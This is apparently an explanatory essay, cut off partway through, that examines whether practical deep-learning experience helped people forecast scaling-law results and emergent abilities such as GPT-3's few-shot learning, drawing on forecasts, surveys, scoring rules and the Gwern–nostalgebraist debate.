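# Did hands-on experience with deep learning help people predict scaling results and emergent abilities?

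## What it would mean for experience to help prediction

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which software learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules, and nearly all of today's leading AI systems use it. For most of the past decade, developers improved these systems mainly by making them larger and training them on more data, which they call scaling. People inside and outside the field have tried to predict what the larger systems would do. Practitioners, who train or design neural networks for a living, sometimes base their predictions on intuitions about these networks that they cannot fully put into words. Critics ask whether those intuitions have ever been evident in forecasts that anyone could check.

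Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, openly reasons this way. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why AI agents that could do an employee's work would take ten years, rather than one or fifty, and admitted that he himself had no way to choose between 5, 10 and 50. Karpathy pointed to about 15 years of seeing people make predictions and how they turned out. He said this had left him with a "general intuition", and "it just feels like a decade to me." But part of the experience he described was watching other people's forecasts, which an attentive outsider could also do.

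The practitioner's essay *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) is about the craft itself. Its author describes it as mostly "vibes" and an attempt to express "tacit knowledge from ML [machine learning] experience and training models". Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made a much bolder claim in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs, had "trusted the trendlines" and so correctly predicted the advances of the preceding years. He left open whether they would be right about the next few years.

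Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had argued nearly the opposite in *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* (2022). They granted that neural-network researchers had persisted through decades of doubt and proved sceptics wrong, but thought this history had taught the field to dismiss doubters as uninformed. They also thought practitioners believed one generic method suits every problem, and so had little sense of where success in one area would carry over to another. If they are right, experience with deep learning could make forecasts worse.

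### Models, loss and benchmarks

A neural network passes data through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, which researchers call a weight or parameter, and a large model has billions of them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as adjusting these strengths when the network makes mistakes. Compute is the computing power this uses. For a leading model, the first stage of training alone takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months.

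A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Jason Wei, writing as a researcher at OpenAI, explained in *Six intuitions about large language models* that this simple task teaches a model many things. For example, the model has to favour Copenhagen over London to continue "The capital of Denmark is", do some arithmetic to continue a first-grade sum, and recognise whether the writer enjoyed a film to finish a sentence about it.

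Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. At each step the model spreads its probability over all the possible next words, and the loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came. If it gave "Copenhagen" 90%, the loss on that word is 0.11; if it gave only 10%, the loss is 2.30. Researchers fit formulas called scaling laws to the losses of small models and use them to estimate how a much larger model will perform, as MIT News explained in 2025. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* compares a larger network to a telescope with a wider aperture, and longer training to a longer exposure, because either one brings out finer detail.

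People care more about what a model can do than about its loss, and researchers measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of graded problems. Benchmark scores are only loosely linked to loss. Wei suggested thinking of the overall loss as a weighted average over a very large number of small tasks. When the overall loss falls from 4 to 3, grammar may not improve at all, because it was already perfect, while mathematics improves a lot. He reported that across about 200 tasks, some scores rose smoothly with model size, some did not change, and some stayed near chance in smaller models and then jumped well above it in larger ones. Researchers call abilities of this last kind emergent.

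A benchmark score also depends on the prompt, the text that the tester gives the model. In few-shot learning, the prompt includes examples of the task, and the model's weights do not change. For example, if the prompt lists three English words with their Spanish translations and then a fourth English word alone, a trained model will often supply the missing translation. Anyone forecasting a score therefore has to guess how cleverly people will prompt the model as well as how good the model will be.

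### Four claims that people run together

Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* (2023), introduced Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, as one of the very few people who had seen scaling coming for years. Praise of this kind can mean at least four things:

- Practitioners expected larger models to have lower loss.
- They expected particular abilities, such as arithmetic or programming, to appear.
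- They expected those abilities at about the right time.
- They did all this better than outsiders, who forecast or write about AI without training models as their work.

Amodei himself distinguished clearly between the first two. He told Patel that loss is "super predictable", sometimes to several significant figures, but that specific abilities are "very hard to predict". His examples, from his work on OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, were when models learn arithmetic and when they learn to code. He compared the difference to that between the average weather and the weather on a particular day.

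Once a scaling law has been published, an outsider can use it to predict loss as well as a practitioner can. Correct predictions of falling loss are therefore much better evidence that experience helps if they came before the formulas. Experience does matter for getting a large training run to follow the curve. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* says this requires getting the training objective, the data, the network's design, the procedure that adjusts the weights, and the computing infrastructure right. But making a run work is a different skill from predicting what the finished model will do. The essay also argues that people apply the laws too broadly, since clear ones exist only for how loss relates to model size and the amount of data from a fixed source.

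People can foresee an ability and still be badly wrong about when it will arrive. Karpathy recalled working at OpenAI on agents that would operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. Such agents now exist, built on top of language models, but he judged the project "way too early" because the networks of the time had not first learned enough about the world. People can also expect an ability too late. Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper reported in Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us* (2023) that machine-learning experts surveyed in 2016 expected AI to write simple sorting programs in about 2026, but it did so in 2021.

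Dates also depend on how much investors will spend, and experience training networks doesn't obviously help people predict that. Cotra and Piper described a 2022 forecasting tournament, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which domain experts competed with superforecasters, generalists chosen for their accurate forecasting records. Both groups expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost about $100 million to $180 million. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues already put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

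Aschenbrenner's own wording makes it hard to credit experience even if practitioners predicted better than outsiders, because anyone can extend a public trendline. If people in the labs did well because they trusted the line, their tacit feel may have contributed only a willingness to believe it. To credit experience, one would want practitioners to have predicted better than both outsiders and a simple extrapolation of the trendline. Even then, inside information, a prior belief in scaling or luck might explain the result.

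### What counts as evidence

A forecast is good evidence if somebody wrote it down and dated it before the result, in terms specific enough to turn out false. "Models will keep improving" is too vague. We also need forecasts from other people who answered the same question at about the same time with about the same public information. And the observer has to choose whose forecasts to count before looking at the results, because some people may be right by luck. If a thousand people each call ten coin tosses, at least one of them will probably get all ten right.

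Selecting failed predictions distorts a forecaster's record as much as selecting successful ones. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* criticised the forecasting record of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk. The critic had found the examples by reading old white papers, blog posts and mailing lists, and later acknowledged that this affects how much anyone should conclude from them.

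A recollection is weaker evidence than a dated forecast, even when it is as believable as Amodei's account of how hands-on work led him to a correct general belief. He told Patel that his views on scaling formed between 2014 and 2017, starting with speech recognition at the Chinese company Baidu. He tried adding layers, training for longer and adding new data, and he saw the same consistent patterns each time. At first he assumed they held only for speech, but then he saw them again in a video game and in robotics. He acknowledged that his fixation on scaling "may just have been random". He also volunteered a mistake. In 2020 he had wondered whether adding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, might be more efficient than scaling further. This candour makes his account more credible, but he gave it in 2023, when the results were already known, to an interviewer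 who was asking because he had been right. A researcher who ran the same kinds of experiments and drew the wrong conclusion would not have been invited.

Written forecasts by practitioners are scarce. Cotra and Piper looked for predictions by machine-learning researchers on two prominent benchmarks in 2021 and found only those of Jacob Steinhardt, the professor who had organised a forecasting contest on them. His impression was that most of his colleagues expected slower progress than he did, but apparently none of them had recorded a numerical forecast.

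In their survey paper *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace and colleagues discussed whether AI experts can foresee AI progress. They cited a long-term study in which political experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. But they also noted that progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy had been impressively regular, as had some trends in AI performance, and that experts could exploit this regularity. A later survey report, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), says its respondents are not known to be unusually skilled at forecasting, though it ranks them among the people best placed to make informed guesses. That seems a reasonable starting assumption. However, these surveys are a weak test of whether training large models improves prediction, because a published AI researcher may never have trained one.

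Asking for a track record is especially fair when forecasters cannot explain their forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a second essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), that a person who offers a bare subjective probability is asking the audience to accept a track record in place of reasons. They also argued that no track record could support estimates of human extinction from AI, because nothing similar has happened before. A track record is easier to build for forecasts of scaling results, because benchmark questions resolve within months or a few years and similar questions follow.

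### Scoring a forecast

Suppose two people forecast whether a model will pass some test by the end of the year. One says 5%, the other says 20%, and the model passes. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The 5% forecast scores (1 − 0.05)², or about 0.90, and the 20% forecast scores (1 − 0.20)², or 0.64. The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A language model's loss is calculated the same way. The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does.

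| Forecast | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not | Log score if it happens | Log score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.0025 | 3.00 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 1.61 | 0.22 |

The likelihood ratio between the two forecasts is 4, because one person gave the event a probability of 20% and the other gave it 5%. A reader who found both forecasts equally believable before the event should favour the 20% forecast by 4 to 1 after it.

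That is some evidence, but not much. Both people thought the event unlikely, and even if 5% was exactly right, the event would still happen one time in twenty. If the same two people had also given the same two numbers on seven other questions where nothing happened, their Brier scores across all eight would be equal. The ratio also can't distinguish somebody who understood this question from somebody who says 20% to every exciting possibility. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* argues that a superforecaster's 17% is useful because the same person says 17% about hundreds of other things, and roughly 17% of them happen.

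Telling the two people apart takes a series of independent questions. If the true chance were 20% every time, it would typically take about 21 questions for the ratio to reach 20 to 1 in favour of the person who kept saying 20%. If it were 5%, it would take about 32 for the ratio to reach 20 to 1 in favour of the other person. Smaller differences take far more questions to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor imagined a forecaster who always knows the true probability and a rival who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. It would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, and a trillion with the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster comes out ahead.

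In AI, it is hard to find forecasting questions whose outcomes are independent. Suppose the two people answer five questions, again with 5% and 20%, and all five events happen. If the events are independent, multiplying the ratios gives 1,024 to 1. But if a single new training method caused all five, they amount to little more than one event, and the ratio should be much nearer to 4 to 1. Steinhardt's contest shows how much can depend on one result. Its forecasters expected the best model to score about 13% on MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems, by the end of June 2022. One paper, published on June 29, raised the record to 50%. If the deadline had been two days earlier, the best published score would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic.

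## Who expected scaling to work before GPT-3

In 2012, before anyone had fitted scaling laws to language models, Armstrong and Sotala's well-known study *How We're Predicting AI* suggested that AI experts were no better than anyone else at predicting when machines would match human intelligence. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI, had collected 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950, and 95 of them gave a timeline. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the year given a 50% chance. He and Sotala then compared the 62 predictions they classed as expert with the 33 they classed as non-expert.

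Experts' predicted dates for human-level AI often differed by fifty years. About a third of the expert predictions (21 of 62) put it 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions. Fifteen predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had no visible advantage over non-experts.

That comparison turned out to rest on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public dataset had no column for expertise. The two authors had apparently misread a column that recorded how each forecaster arrived at a date, where one possible entry was "expert authority". They agreed with her. An expert who gave a model or an argument had therefore counted as a non-expert, and a layperson who relied on experts could count as an expert. Five forecasters appeared in both groups. When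 Armstrong sorted the predictions again by who had made them, the groups did differ:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working directly on human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The figures also show only that the groups gave different dates, not whose dates were more accurate, so the study isn't evidence either way on whether experience helped.

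The error doesn't affect the more useful part of the paper, which discusses when experts predict well. Armstrong and Sotala drew on psychological research to list favourable conditions: the task repeats, the expert gets quick feedback, and the problem breaks into parts. Predicting the date of human-level AI meets almost none of these conditions, but predicting the results of training a network meets several, because a practitioner who guesses how much more data will help can run the experiment and find out. So if experience helps people predict anything, we should expect it to help with error rates and loss before dates.

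### What the curves showed by early 2020

Practitioners had started to measure carefully how error changes with the amount of training data by 2017. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu trained leading networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on portions of the available data, roughly doubling the amount each time. For each portion, they searched for the network size that worked best and measured its error on examples not used in training. The experiments used about 50 years of processor time.

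In all four areas the error followed a power law:

error ≈ α × m^β

Here m is the number of training examples, α is a constant that depends on the problem, and β is a negative number that determines how fast the error falls. Theorists had already derived curves of this shape, usually with β at −0.5 or −1, but people had to train networks to find the actual values, which mostly lay between −0.07 and −0.35. For translation β was about −0.128, so halving the error would take roughly 225 times as much data, compared with four times as much at −0.5. Better network designs lowered the whole curve but did not seem to make it steeper.

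Hestness and colleagues also cited a 2016 speech-recognition paper led by Dario Amodei, then at Baidu, in which errors fell as a power law with more data. This evidence from the time partly supports what Amodei told Patel in 2023 about seeing consistent patterns in speech. The support is only partial because the 2016 result came from adding data to a network of fixed size.

A curve for data doesn't tell a lab how well a particular larger model will do. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) made this complaint about the existing studies. For language models, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, supplied much of what was missing. They worked at OpenAI and published in January 2020, four months before GPT-3. They trained transformers, the type of network used in GPT-2 and GPT-3, with between 768 and 1.5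 billion parameters, leaving out the parameters that represent the vocabulary and word positions. When data and training time were not the limiting factor, the loss L depended on the number of parameters N like this:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion, so we can work out what the formula predicted for the jump between them:

- At 1.5 billion, the fraction in brackets is about 58,700, and raising it to the power 0.076 gives a loss of 2.30.
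- At 175 billion, the fraction is about 503, and the loss is 1.60.

This is a fall of about 30%. In terms of the probability the model gives to the correct token, a loss of 2.30 corresponds to a typical value of about 10%, and a loss of 1.60 to about 20%. (These are geometric averages, and the model does much better on some tokens than others.)

The calculation is a little too generous to GPT-3, because it assumes training until the model stops improving. Kaplan and colleagues advised labs with a fixed computing budget to train a very large model and stop well before that point. Their separate formula for computing power predicts a loss of about 1.8 for a run the size of GPT-3's, which took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. (One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day.)

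Either way, this prediction could have failed. GPT-3 was more than 100 times larger than any model in the study, and Kaplan and colleagues noted that their own formulas must eventually contradict each other. Under their method for efficient training, the amount of data grew only slowly, so at some point the loss predicted from computing power would be lower than the data formula allowed. They estimated that this would happen at around a trillion parameters and 10,000 petaflop/s-days, but said the estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. GPT-3 fell inside that range. They had no theory of when the laws would hold, so expecting scaling to keep working still meant going somewhat beyond the evidence.

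The formula also doesn't predict which tasks a model can do, which is what most people wanted to know. You can't tell from a loss of 1.60 whether a model can add three-digit numbers, translate French or write a working program. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that smooth improvement in loss might hide seemingly qualitative changes in ability, much as steady economic growth doesn't reveal which technologies are behind it. They left it to later research to find out whether lower loss would improve performance on useful tasks.

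Two people could reasonably accept the formula and still disagree about whether to build GPT-3. Doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by only about 5%, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the laws as a case of diminishing returns. People could see a dependable way to improve models or rising costs for shrinking gains, depending on how much they thought small reductions in loss were worth.

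### The people who bet on scale

Some people had formed such a view years earlier, though their backgrounds varied a lot and several had never worked on large neural networks.

Before deep learning was practical, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that AI tends to improve as fast as researchers get faster computers. He estimated that a computer would need to carry out about a billion instructions a second to match the human retina. He multiplied that figure by 100,000 to estimate the requirement for the whole brain, which is about that many times larger. Extending the trend in computer prices, he expected a computer that powerful to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s.

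Moravec did use hands-on experience. He had written robot-vision programs himself, and he described what such programs could do at each level of computing power. He also noticed that learning from examples tended to replace hand-written rules as computers got faster. But he wrongly expected AI research to wait for cheap hardware, because he thought nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one human. Companies later spent far more than that on single models. His predicted dates also changed, so citing only the better one would make him look more prescient. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he put human-level machines about 40 years away, or around 2028, but in *Rise of the Robots*, published a year after the hardware paper, he expected them by 2040.

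Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI lab DeepMind, came from theory, with a 2008 doctoral thesis on mathematical models of superintelligent machines. *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009) records his forecast that human-level AI would arrive around 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval from 2018 to 2036. His argument also started from the growth of computing power. At the end of 2011 he kept the forecast and added that an impressive "proto-AGI" would appear within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. By the end of 2019 researchers had built systems that learned each of these abilities, but nobody had combined them in the way he described. DeepMind's Gato, which came closer, appeared in 2022. This was quite a good forecast for 2011, although its date was too early and he didn't identify larger language models as the way to get there.

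Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, is a much better example of a practitioner who believed in scale. He had trained large networks since his student days and helped build the image-recognition network that drew wide attention to deep learning in 2012. In 2014 he, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le published an influential paper on translation with neural networks. In his conference talk about it that December, Sutskever said that a very big network trained on a big dataset was guaranteed to succeed. This prediction was early, public and bold, but too vague to score, because he did not say at what tasks the network would succeed or how big it had to be.

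Amodei's belief may be nearly as old, but the date is less certain. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026, he said he had set out his view in a 2017 internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which covered AI in general, including robotics and game-playing, rather than language models in particular. He also said that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote it, but OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018. Either he wrote the document a year later than he remembers, or GPT-1 had not yet come out. The discrepancy is small, and *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* takes the view that Amodei had not rewritten history.

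Amodei said Richard Sutton had later published basically the same hypothesis. Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, had worked in AI for decades. In his March 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power had repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge, in fields such as chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. This is a claim about the history of AI, and a reader could check most of it without training a model. Sutton made no specific prediction about language models.

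Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who led the work on the most precise forecast, were relative newcomers to machine learning. Kaplan was a theoretical physicist at Johns Hopkins University as well as a researcher at OpenAI, and McCandlish had also trained in physics. They had published together on neural-network training in 2018, and neither seems to have worked in machine learning for more than a few years before that. Some of their co-authors had longer experience, including Amodei and Alec Radford, who had led the work on GPT-1 and GPT-2. But Kaplan and McCandlish looked for simple regularities across many training runs and compared what they found to the ideal gas law. This approach probably came more from physics than from long experience in deep learning.

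### An outsider's forecast of GPT-3

On 21 March 2019, about a month after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Alexey Turchin posted guesses about GPT-3 on a web forum. Turchin was an outsider. The Arch Mission Foundation (*Alexey Turchin*) describes him as an author of books and articles on existential risk and life extension. He graded his guesses himself after GPT-3 came out.

| Question | Turchin's guess | What happened |
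|---|---|---|
| When will it appear? | 2020 | Right |
| Will OpenAI publicise it? | Not publicly known until 2021; other companies might make open versions first | Wrong: OpenAI announced it in May 2020 |
| What training data? | 400 GB of text, plus pictures | Fairly close on text (570 GB after filtering), wrong on pictures |
| What will it do? | Translate, write text, and convert between text and pictures, at 70% of human performance | Wrong on pictures |
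| How many parameters? | 100 billion to a trillion | Right: 175 billion |
| How much computing power? | No idea | Several thousand petaflop/s-days |

Turchin's guess about size was impressive. Even its low end was 67 times the size of GPT-2, and he made it ten months before Kaplan and colleagues published their formula. His error about pictures is understandable, since OpenAI was working on models that combined images and text, but separately from GPT-3.

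However, OpenAI chose the size, so predicting it meant guessing how far the company would scale, which is different from predicting whether scaling would work. On the question about abilities, Turchin did not mention learning new tasks from examples in the prompt, which turned out to be the most surprising thing about GPT-3. His forecast also came from a busy forum, and people may have noticed it partly because it did well. No practitioner seems to have published answers to the same questions at the time, so we can't say whether one would have done better.

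### The practitioners who did not bet on scale

Google Brain and DeepMind employed many people who had trained neural networks for as long as anyone at OpenAI. Google researchers had invented the transformer in 2017, and in 2019 they trained a language model several times larger than GPT-2. Yet neither lab built a model like GPT-3 before OpenAI did. This is imperfect evidence of what their researchers believed, because a researcher who expected scaling to work could still have failed to get a budget of millions of dollars. But doubt was common even among people who followed scaling closely. Gwern, an independent writer who had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write poetry, admitted in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that he had thought the scaling curves were starting to bend.

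Armstrong and Sotala had argued in 2012 that when many experts with the same skills and experience reach opposite conclusions like this, the conclusions don't come from their skills and experience, and we should discount them.

Experience with deep learning could have helped people predict that scaling would work even if most practitioners got it wrong. Suppose that 10% of experienced practitioners expected scaling to work, compared with 2% of equally well-read outsiders. (These numbers are invented, as nobody ran such a survey.) Experience would then have made people five times as likely to be right, even though 90% of practitioners were wrong. But an observer in 2019 who deferred to practitioners would have sided with the majority, who were wrong. To do better, the observer would have needed a way to identify the right practitioners in advance, and their years of experience training networks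 wouldn't have been enough to go on.

Experience training similar networks at many sizes, or on many amounts of data, may have mattered more. Amodei and the Baidu team had done this and seen the results follow a consistent trend. Most practitioners had little reason to do it, since researchers usually build their reputations by inventing a better method and testing it at one scale. If this explanation is right, the people who expected scaling to work had seen evidence that their colleagues hadn't. It would also explain how Kaplan and McCandlish got so far so quickly, because a newcomer can run a series of experiments and fit a curve to the results.

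The people who expected scaling to work were also connected to each other, so we shouldn't treat their views as independent evidence. Andrew Ng, an early advocate of training larger networks on more data, led the Baidu research group where Amodei worked, and Baidu published the scaling study by Hestness and colleagues soon after Ng left. In *Focus on the Future, Learn From the Past*, Ng names Sutskever as a former postdoc and Le as a former PhD student. Sutskever and Amodei later worked together at OpenAI, and Kaplan and colleagues thanked Sutskever for his comments on their paper. Some of these people may have come to believe in scaling through their own experiments, while others may have adopted the belief from colleagues and then looked for experiments to confirm it.

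## GPT-3 and learning from examples in the prompt, 2020 to 2021

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 on 28 May 2020. The model's loss fell about as far as the scaling laws had suggested, but people were surprised by how well it could pick up a task from examples in its prompt. GPT-3 is therefore a good test of whether hands-on experience helps people foresee abilities as well as loss. OpenAI's researchers had spent more than a year with GPT-2. Two experienced GPT-2 users outside the company read the new results and came to opposite conclusions.

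### What OpenAI tested

At the time, developers usually got a language model to do a task by fine-tuning it, which means adjusting the trained model's weights using thousands of worked examples of that task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) wanted to avoid this because fine-tuning needs a new dataset for every task, whereas people can usually manage with an instruction or a couple of examples.

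Brown and colleagues hypothesized that ordinary training on varied text could teach a model to adapt to its prompt. Text often contains short runs of the same task, such as a quiz with its answers or a list of words with their translations. A model that recognizes the task will predict the next line better, so training favours this skill. After training, the model can apply the skill to examples that a user types into the prompt, which Brown and colleagues called in-context learning. It depends on the model having absorbed many skills during training, so they thought it might improve with model size, much as loss had.

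They trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and tested them in three settings:

- **Zero-shot:** the prompt contains only an instruction.
- **One-shot:** the prompt also contains one worked example.
- **Few-shot:** the prompt contains as many examples as will fit, usually 10 to 100.

On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, the largest model scored 64% zero-shot, 68% one-shot and 71% few-shot. The few-shot score matched or beat every fine-tuned model that also had to answer without looking anything up. Across 42 benchmarks, average scores rose with model size in all three settings, but fastest in the few-shot setting, so larger models benefited more from the examples.

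Arithmetic improved much less evenly. Brown and colleagues gave each model 50 solved problems and then a new one. These are the rounded scores for addition:

| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 5% | Under 1% |
| 2.7 billion | 9% | Under 1% |
| 6.7 billion | 12% | Under 1% |
| 13 billion | 56% | 8% |
| 175 billion | 100% | 80% |

GPT-3 had not simply memorised the answers. The researchers searched its training data for 2,000 of the three-digit addition problems and found only 17. When it got a sum wrong, it had often failed to carry a one, a mistake people make when working out a sum.

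On other tasks, GPT-3 was far behind fine-tuned models. On the high-school part of RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions from English exams in China, it scored 47% and the best fine-tuned model scored 90%. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49%, about the same as the 50% expected from guessing.

### What the builders had foreseen

OpenAI's researchers had already seen a weak form of in-context learning in GPT-2. In their 2019 paper on the model, Alec Radford and colleagues speculated that a large enough language model would start to infer and perform the tasks it came across in text, because doing so would help it predict the text. They prompted GPT-2 to translate by showing it pairs of English and French sentences, but it translated badly. It also answered only about 4% of the questions in a benchmark called Natural Questions, though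 this was about five times as many as the smallest version of the model answered. They suggested that small size had been limiting the performance of such systems.

The people training the models showed real foresight in describing the general idea in print over a year before GPT-3. Turchin, forecasting from outside the field, missed it. But Radford and colleagues did not say how large a model would have to be or how well it would perform, and a score of 4% gave other people little reason to back the idea.

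It's harder to tell how confident OpenAI was when it trained GPT-3. Brown and colleagues wrote only that strong gains from scale were "plausible", and they published this alongside the results. Four months earlier, several of the same people had left the question open in their scaling-law paper. Still, OpenAI thought the experiment was worth several million dollars of computing power.

Public statements from before the result are rare and vague. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern quotes Sutskever saying in summer 2019 that a network with enough computing power and data "will do amazing things", and comparing the field to alchemy. The comparison fits someone who expected impressive results but could not say which ones.

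Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that Amodei deserved some credit because he had "clearly called it in advance". This is more believable than praise from an ally because Yudkowsky disagreed with Amodei about other things, but Yudkowsky did not say what Amodei had predicted or when. Looking back in 2023, Amodei gave arithmetic as one example of an ability that is hard to predict, and the table above shows why.

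### Two experienced readers who disagreed

In late May 2020, the blogger nostalgebraist (2020) published a critique titled "GPT-3: a disappointing paper". He described himself as a machine-learning practitioner and part of the language-processing research community, but did not say where he worked. He had written technical explanations of transformers and built a chatbot around GPT-2.

Gwern trained networks too, outside any lab. Besides his poetry work with GPT-2, he had experimented with older networks that generate text one character at a time. He defended GPT-3 in the comments on nostalgebraist's post and set out his view at length in his essay. Two people with similar experience of GPT-2 had read the same paper and disagreed, which is roughly a natural experiment. The comparison is imperfect because Gwern kept revising the essay for months, and by then he had used GPT-3 himself.

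nostalgebraist had several complaints. GPT-3 was simply a bigger GPT-2, he wrote, and everyone already knew that bigger transformers worked better. He also doubted that the model was learning much from its examples. In one of the paper's graphs, the score on a group of language tasks went up when the prompt included one example but then stayed almost flat as the number increased. He had at first missed another graph, in which larger models did benefit more from extra examples. He thought it was more impressive but did not change his mind.

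He was particularly puzzled by the arithmetic tests. If a model can already add, he reasoned, one or two examples should be enough to show it that the user wants addition, so he didn't see what a fiftieth could contribute. In the paper's results, GPT-3 scored 77% on two-digit addition with no examples, 99.6% with one and 100% with 50, so he was right that the examples after the first helped very little. But on three-digit addition it scored 66% with one example and 80% with 50. The extra examples helped there, although we can't tell from the scores whether they taught the model to add or only made the task clearer.

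His best argument came from the paper's appendix, which plots each task separately against model size. Loss had fallen smoothly as models grew, but many task scores had not improved as steadily. On WiC, physical common sense and most of the reading-comprehension tests, the few-shot curves were almost flat by 175 billion parameters and well below the scores of fine-tuned models. He found more encouraging trends in translation, some common-sense tests and the made-up tasks such as arithmetic. But if the flat curves stayed flat, few-shot learning would not reach human level on many tasks, however large the model became.

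A commenter called dxu replied that a flat curve could mean either that the network's design was unsuited to the task or that the model was still too small and its score would jump later. As evidence for the second possibility, dxu listed eight tasks, including arithmetic, on which scores had barely moved and then improved quickly. nostalgebraist looked at the graphs again and thought most of these jumps were noise, and he was probably right about some of them. One of the eight, CommitmentBank, had only 56 questions in the set used for these graphs, so a model with a true accuracy of 70% would often score 6 points too high or too low by luck. But noise can't explain a rise from 8% to 80% on three-digit addition.

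dxu also asked nostalgebraist directly what his past experience would have led him to predict about a model with 175 billion parameters. He answered that he would have expected lower loss, similar improvement on tasks, and fine-tuned models to stay well ahead. All of this was roughly correct, but dxu pointed out that it amounted to saying that trends would continue for some unknown distance. nostalgebraist explained that he had cited his experience for a different claim, about whether few-shot learning would be useful. In his practical work, spending a few days preparing a dataset for fine-tuning had beaten anything he could do without one.

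### The case for taking GPT-3 seriously

Despite the tone of their exchange, Gwern and nostalgebraist both thought the standard benchmarks were a poor guide to what these models could do. nostalgebraist wondered why OpenAI had given so little attention to an experiment in which GPT-3 used invented words correctly in sentences after reading their definitions, and Gwern urged people to read the model's writing instead of its scores. But nostalgebraist thought GPT-2 already had most of this understanding, though less reliably, while Gwern thought GPT-3 had gained an ability that GPT-2 mostly lacked.

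*The Scaling Hypothesis* explains why a small improvement in loss might matter. Early in training, a model learns easy things that come up constantly, such as spelling and common words. The mistakes that remain are rarer and harder to avoid. Suppose one model picks "he" or "she" at random when a sentence refers back to a woman, and another always gets it right. Any reader would notice the difference, but Gwern calculated that it changes the average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Keeping track of who is alive in a story, or following an argument to its conclusion, might lower the loss even less. So the last small reductions in loss may require what we would call reasoning.

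This argument makes it reasonable to expect new abilities from lower loss, but we can't use it to predict which abilities will appear or when. Gwern acknowledged this, writing that he knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively that the new abilities would appear where they did. He also admitted that the argument hadn't convinced him until he saw GPT-3's results, because he had thought a model might need impossible amounts of text or computing power before it learned anything deep.

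He appears to have overstated how much the loss fell from GPT-2 to GPT-3. He wrote that it fell by about half, from 3.3 to 1.73, but he calculated GPT-2's figure using base-2 logarithms, while GPT-3's comes from a formula that uses natural logarithms. With natural logarithms for both, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 and the fall was only about 25%. This arguably strengthens his case, since the new abilities came with an even smaller improvement in prediction. He also asked what another 30% reduction might bring, which on the corrected figures would be a bigger step than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

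### Which parts held up

nostalgebraist developed his criticism in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), an unfinished draft that he published while warning that he no longer fully endorsed it. He argued that few-shot tests mix up two skills: working out which task the user means, and doing the task. When a larger model scores higher, it may have improved at either. He compared fine-tuning to putting food at the end of a maze, because it gives the model a reason to show what it can do.

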